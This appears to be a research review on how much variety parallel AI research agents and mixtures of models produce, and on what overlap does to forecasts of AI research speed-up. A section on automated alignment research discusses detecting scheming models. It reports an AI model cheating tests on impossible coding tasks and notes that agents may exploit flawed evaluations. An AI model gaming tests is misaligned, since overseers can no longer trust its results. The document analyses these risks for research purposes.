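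Both formats seemed to work during the discussion. Private drafts gave the agents more varied starting points, and subgroups kept criticism going for longer. The final proposals, however, are evidence against using private drafts. The table shows the scores within a topic.

| Model and personas | Open discussion | Private first drafts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
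| DeepSeek-V3, first-year students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1, experts from different fields | 2.82 | 2.53 |

Private drafts lowered the senior researchers' score on all 20 topics, but the difference for students was not significant. With GPT-5.1, private drafts did beat another format, called standard discussion by Chen and colleagues, which scored only 1.66. Agents spoke in turn in both open formats, so it is unclear why the two scored so differently.

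One possible explanation is that having an agent write a private first draft is the same as asking a fresh session for one idea, which produced the most overlap in the experiments on product ideas. Every group would then start its discussion from the ideas the model produces most often. In an open discussion, the second agent has to respond to the first, which may lead different groups to different ideas. This is a conjecture, and the formats also differed in other ways, such as a leader joining in the fourth round when agents wrote private drafts. Subgroups did not help every model either, since they reduced variety with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

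### Critics, rounds and new collaborators

Criticism can reduce repeated ideas even when the critic and the proposer are the same model. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini agents generate ideas on the seven topics from the study by Si and colleagues. One agent proposed ideas, one or more agents criticized them, and the proposer revised them. Each set-up produced 700 ideas, and the researchers measured the share that remained after removing duplicates at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8.

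| Set-up | Share of ideas kept |
|---|---|
| No criticism | 69% |
| One critic, one round | 77% |
| Two, three or four critics | 78%, 80%, 79% |
| Two, three or four rounds | 80%, 85%, 86% |
| Critic with a specialist persona | 76% |
| Proposer with a specialist persona | 81% |

Adding rounds helped more than adding critics. With 700 ideas, the differences of one to three points between one critic and several could easily be chance, but the rise from 77 to 85 percent with three rounds probably is not. However, each revision may add details that lower the embedding similarity between two versions of the same idea, so some of the gain could come from those details rather than from different ideas.

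A specialist persona, such as a physicist, increased the variety of ideas when given to the proposer but not when given to the critic. Giving it to the critic slightly improved quality, and that set-up supplied 55 percent of the ten top-ranked ideas in a contest with the ordinary one-critic set-up. GPT-4 judged the contest, and no human rated the ideas. Ueda and colleagues recommend three critics with two or three rounds, but they varied the number of critics and the number of rounds separately, so they did not test the combination.

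VirSci, a system that Su, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Many Heads Are Better Than One*, describe, models its agents on real scientists and lets them choose their collaborators. If scientist *i* has worked with scientist *j* $A_{ij}$ times, the program adds 1 to every count and sets the probability of an invitation at

$$P_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} + 1}{\sum_k (A_{ik} + 1)}$$

where *k* runs over all the scientists. A colleague from nine earlier projects is therefore ten times as likely to receive an invitation as a stranger, but strangers still have a chance. The team discusses a topic and passes its ideas from agent to agent, and each agent either refines an earlier idea or proposes a new one. The agents then keep the three ideas in which they have most confidence and vote for the most novel, without seeing the discussion.

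The teams' ideas were 13.8 percent closer than a single agent's to research that scientists later published, and they scored 44.1 percent higher on potential impact. Teams of new collaborators tended to produce more novel ideas, as they do among human scientists. Su and colleagues compared each idea with the literature but did not measure how much different teams' ideas overlapped. A laboratory that adopted the procedure could therefore get better ideas from every team while the teams still repeated each other.

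### The case for groups of different agents

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that AI developers should aim for communities of different agents instead of one ever more capable model. Such a community can search more widely, keep pursuing unpopular hypotheses, and let some members take risks while others check the evidence. They distinguish three sources of variety: random sampling, personas, and differences in the models themselves. Personas can change which parts of a problem an agent considers, but a critic with the same weights as the proposer will usually share its gaps in knowledge.

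One proposal is to have some groups of agents work separately. In a single hierarchy, a cautious manager could stop a risky idea before anyone has developed it. In a looser community, separate groups publish finished results, and others review or replicate them.

Singer and Garzino Demo base their argument on theory and the history of science, and ran no experiments with AI agents. They cite a theorem by Hong and Page for the claim that diverse groups can outperform groups of experts, but the theorem applies to problems difficult enough that individual experts get stuck. On an easier problem, several copies of the best model may do better than a mixed team. Singer and Garzino Demo also expect AI agents to avoid most of the harms of human disagreement, such as personal tension. In the transcripts from Chen and colleagues, however, the problem is that agents hardly disagree at all.

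### Choosing what to share

Completely cutting off communication between parallel agents seems to worsen their results, so it is more useful for a laboratory to consider which information they should share and when. In work by Tan and colleagues, a team that shared its results beat four isolated agents. Anthropic's copies also scored lower without their forum, though that comparison had only one run per condition.

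Private first drafts take few resources, but the evidence for them is the weakest. They may work better when combined with assigned directions or random picks from long lists, but nobody has tested either combination.

A register of claimed directions would let each copy record what it plans to do before it starts. On the uneven list of 200 ideas from earlier, ten isolated copies find 7.6 distinct ideas on average, while ten copies that avoid ideas already claimed in a register find ten. The entries have to be broad, or six differently shaped schedules in the invented laboratory could all be registered as separate ideas. Leaving scores out of the register would probably help, because copies could then see which directions are taken without being drawn toward the current leader.

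The evidence for registers is indirect. The model that Si and colleagues used repeated itself even though it could see the titles of its earlier ideas, but it is much harder to avoid repeating thousands of ideas than ten.

There is good evidence for delayed sharing from simulations, but almost none from agents that run experiments. The right delay also depends on facts that the laboratory doesn't have. In the leaderboard example, opening the leaderboard after two rounds would still have shown the schedule ahead of the optimizer, 4 percent to 2. Waiting until the end would have left no time to build on the optimizer. A direct test would give several teams the same model, task and budget, and vary only when they first see each other's results.

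A coordinator could allocate branches, but this can go wrong, as it did in the leader-led groups, where leaders assigned parts of one proposal and then merged the answers. A coordinator for parallel research should instead assign competing directions and leave the copies to develop them separately, as Anthropic's experimenters did with the vague directions in April. It could also require every direction to keep at least one copy for a fixed number of experiments, regardless of its leaderboard scores. In the example, a minimum of three rounds would have kept the optimizer from being abandoned, while the other three copies shared their schedule results from the start.

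This protection wastes a lot of effort when there are many directions, because each poor one occupies a copy until its minimum runs out. With ten copies and ten protected directions, no copy would be free to follow up a success. If the coordinator is another copy of the same model, its list of directions comes from the same probabilities as the copies' own ideas, so the list is unlikely to include a direction that none of them would propose.

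## Shared blind spots and mixtures of different models

A laboratory can replace some of the copies with a different model to find directions that none of the copies would propose. This helps only if the new model has different blind spots, and several studies suggest that the blind spots of different models overlap.

### What a second model can add

Running more sessions of one model will almost certainly not produce an idea that has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each session. If another model proposes the idea in 5 percent of its sessions, running 14 sessions of that model gives about an even chance of getting it.

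But each session of the new model takes the place of a session of the old one. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a session of model A proposes idea *i*, and $r_i$ the chance for model B. If *n* sessions are split evenly between the models, the chance that all of them miss the idea is

$$(1-p_i)^{n/2}(1-r_i)^{n/2} = \sqrt{(1-p_i)^n\,(1-r_i)^n}$$

The chance that a mixed team misses an idea is the geometric mean of the chances that an all-A team and an all-B team would miss it. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so a mixed team finds at least as many ideas as the average of the two single-model teams, though it can find fewer than the better of the two.

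Suppose a problem has ten worthwhile ideas. A session of model A has a 10 percent chance of proposing each of six of them and never proposes the other four. A session of model B, which is weaker, has a 5 percent chance of proposing each of four ideas and never proposes the rest. The table gives the expected number of worthwhile ideas found.

| Team | 10 sessions | 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A only | 3.9 | 6.0 |
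| Half B, which proposes the four ideas A lacks | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| Half B, which proposes four of A's six ideas | 3.0 | 6.0 |

With ten sessions, a mixture of models A and B does worse than A alone, even when B proposes exactly the ideas that A misses, because A's sessions are more productive. The mixture starts to do better at about 18 sessions. If B proposes only ideas that A already proposes, the mixture never does better than A alone.

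Copies of one model can also share errors of judgment. If each copy independently has a 70 percent chance of accepting a flawed result, a majority vote of 11 copies accepts it 92 percent of the time, so adding copies makes the mistake more likely. Adding a different model improves the vote only if that model is more likely to reject the result than the copies are.

### The same wrong answers

The largest test of whether models have different blind spots is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Kim, Garg and colleagues took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by HuggingFace, a company that hosts open models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

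| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Helm questions have three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most HuggingFace questions have nine wrong options, which makes chance agreement rarer. All pairs of models on HuggingFace and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

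Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but models from different companies still shared many. On Helm, the regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, rising to 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The more accurate models, which a laboratory would most like to combine, therefore tend to have the most similar errors.

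The comparison with chance makes the overlap look somewhat worse than it is. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Both leaderboards also use questions from MMLU, whose answer key contains some errors. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so these questions could make up a larger share of their apparent errors and explain some of the increase in overlap with accuracy.

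Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect models' judgments of other models. A judge that compares answers with its own gives credit for wrong answers it shares and marks down correct answers to questions it gets wrong. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so part of the agreement was justified. But a laboratory that screens research proposals with many different models could find that all of them reject the same good idea.

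### Forecasts that miss together

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on a question is the forecast minus the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

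The models dated from 2025, but some questions had been settled as early as 2019, so the training data may have included the outcomes. Spiro flagged as possible leaks the 27 percent of questions on which all three models were right and more than 95 percent confident. Without these questions, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the full set. The filter can miss leaks that affected only one model or left a model less confident, but there is no sign that leakage caused the high correlation.

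The way Spiro calculates errors is a bigger problem. Spiro subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast, which makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters each toss a coin to choose between 30 and 70 percent, and half of the events happen. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research and may have been calculated differently. We therefore can't use the correlations to measure how much the models' mistakes overlap.

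The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. The average of their forecasts would still be 11 points too high.

The models may have learned some of these errors from people. Across five subject areas, the pattern of the models' errors had a correlation of 0.87 with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared. Five areas are too few to be confident, but if the resemblance is real, any model trained on the same human writing could learn the same errors.

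### Similar answers to open questions

Research proposals have no answer key, so studies of open-ended requests may be a closer comparison. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 prompts from a collection of about 26,000 real requests to chatbots, such as writing a motto or describing a product. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each prompt.

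In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in China and the United States, averaged 0.81. Jiang and colleagues conclude that mixing models may add little real diversity if their training is similar.

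It is hard to tell from these numbers how often two answers contain the same idea. Answers to unrelated prompts have similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this range is just a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, using answers shared by Jiang and colleagues to examine pairs that responded to the same prompt with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model identified the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Two models with an average similarity of 0.71 could therefore be proposing mostly different ideas.

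The evidence for repetition within one model is stronger. In one test by Jiang and colleagues, 61 percent of pairs from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas.

Counting the ideas directly avoids the problem of scale. For the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the original answers they examined, which came from 43 open models, 90 percent compared time to a river. Of 750 new answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 81 percent did. For this prompt, a mixture of models would mostly produce more river metaphors.

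However, time drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers but dropped those answers because they suspected language models had written most of them.

### Are models becoming more alike?

The value of a mixture will also change if newer models converge. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind* and took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for original uses of everyday objects. Patel and colleagues then measured the cosine distance between answers from models that different providers had released around the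 same time.

The average distance between the earliest and latest releases fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the real requests. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each period, so that providers with many models would not dominate. The trend was downward every time.

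The trend's direction is therefore solid on this measure, but the measure may be misleading. It represents each model's whole list of uses for an object as a single embedding, so newer models could look more alike because their lists have a similar length or layout. Each model also answered each prompt only once.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. They compared one release per year, from 2024 to 2026, in each of five families of open models. The distance between models fell by 10.0 percent when they measured it with embeddings of whole answers, but rose by 9.6 percent when they matched answers sentence by sentence. Sentence matching also correlated better with people's ratings of how similar pairs of answers were in meaning (0.61, compared with 0.42 for whole-answer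 embeddings). So the models may be covering the same topics while saying increasingly different things about them.

Meanwhile, 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly showed individual models' own answers growing more alike. Adding a different model instead of a second copy therefore helps more than it did in 2024. The table compares the two options for 18 recent models.

| Average distance between answers | Same model | Different models |
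|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 |

By both measures, answers from different models are further apart than answers from copies of one model, though by only 22 percent when measured by sentence matching. These were mostly small models answering everyday requests. In Tang and Yang's data on research ideas, the distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, below the 0.599 for human papers.

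Training for similar goals may explain some of the overlap between different companies' models. Qiu and colleagues followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their training. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Sentence matching also showed them becoming more alike during preference training.

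### Mixtures against copies of the strongest model

More varied answers do not guarantee better results. The fairest test compares a mixture's answers with an equal number from its strongest model, and the results so far are mixed.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) popularized a method in which several models answer a question and another model, the aggregator, merges their answers. In its experiments, using different models consistently worked better than using the same model repeatedly.

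Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, using the same six open models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares answers to general instructions with GPT-4's, merging one answer from each model gave a win rate of 59.1 percent. Merging six answers from the strongest model with the same aggregator gave 65.7 percent. That model scored 53.1 percent alone, while the other five scored between 25.4 and 43.9 percent.

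Li and colleagues then gave mixtures a better chance by combining three models with different specialties. They compared 13 combinations of six answers with six answers from the best model for each test.

| Six answers from | General knowledge | Code reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best mixture for that test | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| The best single model for that test | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

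The single model won each time, though by very little on general knowledge. The laboratory also had to know which model was best at each kind of task. When the researchers combined the three kinds of task into one test, two mixtures outperformed copies of a single model by 0.17 and 0.35 percent.

A weak model is especially harmful when an aggregator has to merge its answer with the others. In parallel research, a laboratory can often test proposals separately and discard the bad ones. A weak model then wastes its share of the experiments, but it doesn't make the other models' ideas worse.

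Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, report the most favorable result for mixtures. On seven standard benchmarks, two diverse agents matched or beat sixteen identical ones. They explain this with the number of effective channels, *K*, which counts agents that reason in nearly the same way as one source of information. If each effective channel supplies a share α of the information still missing, the share that remains missing after *K* channels is at most

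$$(1-\alpha)^K$$

With α = 0.5, two fully different agents leave at most 25 percent missing, while sixteen near-identical agents that count as only 1.5 channels could leave up to 35 percent missing.

The result is weaker evidence on whether to mix other models with the strongest one available, because Yang and colleagues compared the mixture with the average of runs that used one model at a time. A mixture can beat that average without beating the best model in it. The three models were also old and small, with 7 to 8 billion weights each. Some of the benefit came from personas rather than from mixing models. When Yang and colleagues assigned different personas to agents drawn from the same three models, a vote on school arithmetic improved by 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points.

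### Different models running experiments

*AlphaLab* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents by giving each model up to 50 experiments to find the best way to train a small language model in 20 minutes on one GPU. The score was prediction error in bits per byte, so lower was better.

| Model running the research | Best score | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.758 | 10 layers, width 752 |
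| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.869 | 11 layers, width 768 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.970 | 8 layers, width 512 |
| GPT-5.1-mini | none valid | |

The researchers ran the experimental phase with GPT-5.2 five times. Its best scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020, and none was close to the Opus result. A laboratory using only GPT-5.2 would have gained far more from one Opus campaign than from several more with GPT-5.2.

For a laboratory that already had Opus, adding GPT-5.2 would have raised the score on this task only if GPT-5.2's ideas improved the Opus design. The weaker models also wasted experiments. About 38 percent of GPT-5.2's experiments failed, and GPT-5.1-mini ran 33 experiments without ever calculating the score correctly.

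Hogan and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 and Opus write faster GPU code and forecast road traffic. The two models found different kinds of solutions on all three tasks, and neither did best on every one. Hogan and colleagues suggest that a campaign with several models would search more widely, but they ran each model separately and usually only once. To test the idea, they would need to compare a mixed team with an equally expensive team of Opus copies.

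The less a model's failures overlap with those of the rest of the team, the weaker it can be without lowering the team's chances of success. In the earlier example, ten branches, each with a 10 percent chance of success and a correlation of 0.5 between them, had a 26 percent chance of at least one success. If five of the ten branches instead run an equally good model whose hard problems are unrelated to the first model's, that chance rises to 38 percent. Even if the second model succeeds only 3 percent of the time, the team still does as well as ten copies of the first. But if the second model is less likely to succeed on every problem, including it always lowers the team's chances.

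Real models probably lie between these extremes. Since a laboratory often can't tell in advance which model suits a new problem, it could give each one a few experiments and move the rest of the budget toward those that produce useful results. It would lose little if one model turned out to be best, and it would learn whether the others contribute anything new.

### Research that looks sounder than it is

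Shared errors are more dangerous when nobody can check the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses copies of one model for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The copies study whether the next model is safe to release. The company must then combine their results into an estimate of the chance that the new model is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

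Suppose ten papers each find evidence against scheming. If the papers are independent, ten are far more reassuring than one. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong. Even if each paper is sound on its own terms, an overall estimate that treats them as independent will be too confident.

To illustrate the danger, suppose the new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before any research. Suppose also that a paper is reassuring 90 percent of the time if the model is safe and 30 percent of the time if it is not. Each independent reassuring paper then triples the odds of safety, and ten such papers would raise them to about 59,000 to 1.

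Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers will be reassuring whether or not the model is safe. The chance of ten reassuring papers is then 41 percent for a safe model and 10 percent for an unsafe one. That puts the odds of safety at about 4 to 1, barely better than the 3 to 1 from a single paper when the theory is certain to be right.

Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves. They expect the problem to be worse for AI agents, which may have the same weights, training data and training process. Agents also produce more papers, so there are more hidden connections to find. Because training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors are likely ones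 that reviewers miss.

Picking a few key papers would make the connections easier to follow, but if an agent picks them, the company has to trust the agent's judgment instead. Using models from several companies removes the shared weights, but Kim and colleagues found that different models' errors overlap, which suggests the papers would still not be independent.

The argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured how strongly errors correlate across a body of AI-written alignment research, but it is convincing about agreement. If ten copies read the same paper and all approve it, their approval is weak evidence, because whatever misled one would probably mislead the others. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that someone monitoring such a system would see only agents agreeing with high confidence, just as they would see if the answer were right.

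### How a shared error comes to light

An experiment can contradict all the copies at once, because the result does not depend on what they believe. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments counted against the aether even though most physicists believed in it, and physicists later abandoned the idea. In AlphaLab, GPT-5.1-mini recognized its faulty calculation because the scores ranged from zero to infinity, but only after it had used up its budget. In Anthropic's April experiment, only a test on a commercial model showed that one of the team's best methods brought no clear gain there.

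Experiments give less protection against a model's blind spots when the same model designs them. In AlphaLab, one agent writes the evaluation program, a fresh agent checks it for mistakes, and a third runs tests. This can catch careless slips, but all three agents run on the same model and may overlook the same flaw. If the score itself is wrong, the agents will pursue the wrong goal in every later experiment. Agents may also exploit a flawed test. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 percent of attempts at impossible coding tasks.

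A mathematical proof is even safer if a program checks every step, because the program does not share the model's blind spots. Without that check, a proof can be persuasive but wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues cite examples from recent models. Even a valid proof can rest on a false assumption about the real system. For instance, a team could prove that a model is safe under certain conditions without noticing that those conditions will not hold once people use it.

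The warning from Bowkis and colleagues therefore applies most to predictions about systems that nobody can safely test, such as whether a highly capable model would turn against its users, and least to goals that a laboratory can measure directly, such as faster training. A mistake in such a prediction might come to light only after a company has released a dangerous model, whereas in most sciences later work corrects earlier mistakes. Anthropic's August experiments fall between these cases. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) limits its conclusions to problems that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

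Laboratories could measure shared blind spots before relying on a second model as a reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with help from AI agents. Suppose a model misses 20 of 100 hidden errors, and a different model also misses 20. If their mistakes are independent, the second model should miss only about 4 of the first model's 20. If it misses 15 of them, it is a poor check on the first, even if another company built it. The laboratory should also run a second copy of the first model on the same papers, because a different model is worth using instead only if it catches more of those 20 errors than the copy does.

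## What overlap does to estimates of research speed-up

Forecasts of how far AI will speed up research need a figure for what a larger workforce is worth. Most growth models raise the number of researchers, *N*, to a power and treat the result as the effective research input:

$$N^{\lambda}$$

The parallelization exponent λ is 1 if *N* researchers accomplish *N* times as much as one, and lower if some of their effort goes to waste. At λ = 0.6, 1,000 researchers accomplish about 63 times as much as one, and doubling their number raises that by 52 percent. At λ = 0.4, they accomplish about 16 times as much as one, and doubling their number adds 32 percent.

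*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that efficiency gains act like population growth for AI researchers, because they let the same chips run more copies. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), even the current pace of these gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 once AI does all the research. Research input would then increase 100-fold if λ is 1, but only 16-fold if λ is 0.6 and about sixfold if λ is 0.4.

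The exponent combines duplicated effort with losses that would remain even if every copy had different ideas. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reviews two rules about such losses. Brooks's law holds that the burden of communication grows with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form 499,500. Amdahl's law concerns work that has to happen in sequence. If a share *s* of a project cannot run in parallel, the most that *N* workers can speed it up is

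$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

With *s* at 5 percent, 1,000 workers finish less than 20 times as fast as one. Removing all the overlap would therefore raise λ, but probably not to 1.

### Where the values come from

There is little evidence for any particular value of λ. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt discussed these losses in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). One participant in the comments said 0.4 was about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies on estimates that assume λ is 1.

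Historical growth rates can't settle the question, because they do not separate λ from the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The usual model is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where *A* is the level of technology, $\dot A / A$ its growth rate, *S* the number of researchers and α a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. If technology and the number of researchers both grow steadily, the two effects cancel, so λ times the growth rate of researchers equals β times the growth rate of technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 4 percent a year for researchers and 1.25 percent for technology. Those rates fit λ = 1 with β = 3.2 exactly as well as λ = 0.4 with β = 1.28.

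The choice starts to matter when the workforce grows much faster than before. In one of the paper's scenarios, research effort grows about fivefold a year for a decade once AI contributes as much as people do. Technology ends up around 50 times as advanced, which would normally take more than 300 years. The table below shows the results of solving the same equation with different exponents.

| λ before the decade | λ during the decade | Rise in technology | Years of normal progress |
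|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48-fold | 310 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 22-fold | 250 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 9-fold | 175 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 5-fold | 130 |

In the last row, copies lose more to overlap and coordination than the human researchers before them did. That roughly halves the progress compared with an exponent of 0.6 throughout, but 130 years of progress in a decade would still be extraordinary.

### One exponent for every team size

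A single exponent is hard to defend over a wide range of team sizes. With λ = 0.4, 1,000 researchers do as much as 100 researchers working 2.5 times as fast, which seems reasonable. But it also implies that 1,000 researchers do only as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe.

The two lists of 200 ideas from earlier show how duplication alone could change the exponent λ. If research input is the number of distinct ideas that isolated copies propose, each tenfold increase in copies implies a different λ.

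| Increase in copies | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

A laboratory that tested the even list with up to 100 copies would see almost no loss and would badly overestimate what 1,000 copies could do. On the uneven list, the exponent rises for a while because the copies have already found the ten favorites and are still finding rarer ideas. Both exponents eventually fall toward zero because the lists are finite. Real research is less limited because each discovery can suggest new ideas, but those take time.

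*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives another reason to expect a falling exponent. A fast-growing AI workforce could first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide, leaving later copies with tasks that are harder to divide.

### Duplication among human researchers

People repeat each other's research too. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Fletcher, in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)*, mentions a modern case from an economics meeting, where two teams had asked basically the same question about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, around the same time.

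Simultaneous discovery can happen even if researchers do not think alike. If 1,000 groups each picked one of 1,000 equally attractive problems at random, about 26 percent of the problems would have two or more groups working on them, and 37 percent would have none. Not all of this duplication is wasteful. *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that parallel workstreams may rediscover the same innovations and dilute the return on research, but also predicts that competing solutions will differ in technical approach, so combining them can be worthwhile. Copies with the same weights and scaffold are less likely to differ in their approach.

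An exponent estimated from human researchers already includes the effect of their duplicated work. To apply it to copies of a model, a forecaster has to know whether copies lose more or less to duplication than people do. Copies may lose more because they lack the differences in education and experience that a new employee brings.

Other differences between copies and human researchers favor the copies. A growing field may have to hire less able people, but each added copy is as capable as the first. Copies can share code and experiment records without years of training. Rival companies also keep results secret and repeat each other's work. Trammell points out that AI models, unlike human researchers, will presumably not leave to start such companies.

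Sharing ideas can remove exact repeats, but it cannot add ideas that no copy would propose. In small teams, copies might therefore lose less to overlap than people do, while in very large teams they might lose more. This is conjecture that cannot be tested with historical data, because human research has never grown a hundredfold in a few years.

### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI that does all AI research would keep speeding up its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. The analysis depends on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time cumulative research doubles. Each doubling in quality takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, while progress gradually slows if *r* is below 1.

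Forethought estimates *r* by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, mostly using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. Its central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for other kinds of improvement and for a fixed supply of chips, Forethought's overall guess is about 0.5 to 2.

In the growth equation above, *r* equals λ/β, so an estimate of *r* from human history depends on the λ of human researchers. If λ is lower for copies, *r* falls in proportion. Suppose λ is 0.6 for people and 0.4 for copies. An *r* of 1.4 would then become 0.93, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Estimates of *r* range from below 1 to above 1, so even a moderate difference in λ between people and copies could change the conclusion.

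Whether overlap lowers λ depends on how it grows with team size. If half of all copies were redundant at every team size, the effective input would be halved, but λ would stay the same and one further doubling of efficiency would make up for the loss. Overlap threatens the feedback loop only if the redundant share keeps growing as the laboratory adds copies, as it does in both lists of 200 ideas.

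The report's main projection leaves out the loss that a λ below 1 represents, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. With *r* = 3 and a first doubling that takes a month, each later doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before, and the fifth takes about five days. If *r* stays at 3 but λ is 0.5, the 63 percent becomes 79 percent, so progress still accelerates, but less sharply, and the fifth doubling takes 12 days.

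The exponent λ also affects the starting speed. Forethought puts the current doubling time of AI software at about six months. Shortening it to one month only by adding researchers would take six times as many if λ is 1, 20 times as many if it is 0.6, and 88 times as many if it is 0.4. Forethought expects AI to supply orders of magnitude more research labor than people do, so all three increases may be achievable. But an exponent estimated from human researchers would apply only if the AI labor were about as varied as human labor.

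In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several sectors at once. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if tasks are automated quickly enough. Overlap is a different kind of obstacle, because automating more tasks with the same model does not make its copies' ideas more varied.

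### Slow corporations

Greenblatt compares three imaginary companies. Each has the same amount of computing power for AI research, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a leading AI company | Level of the world's 100 best |

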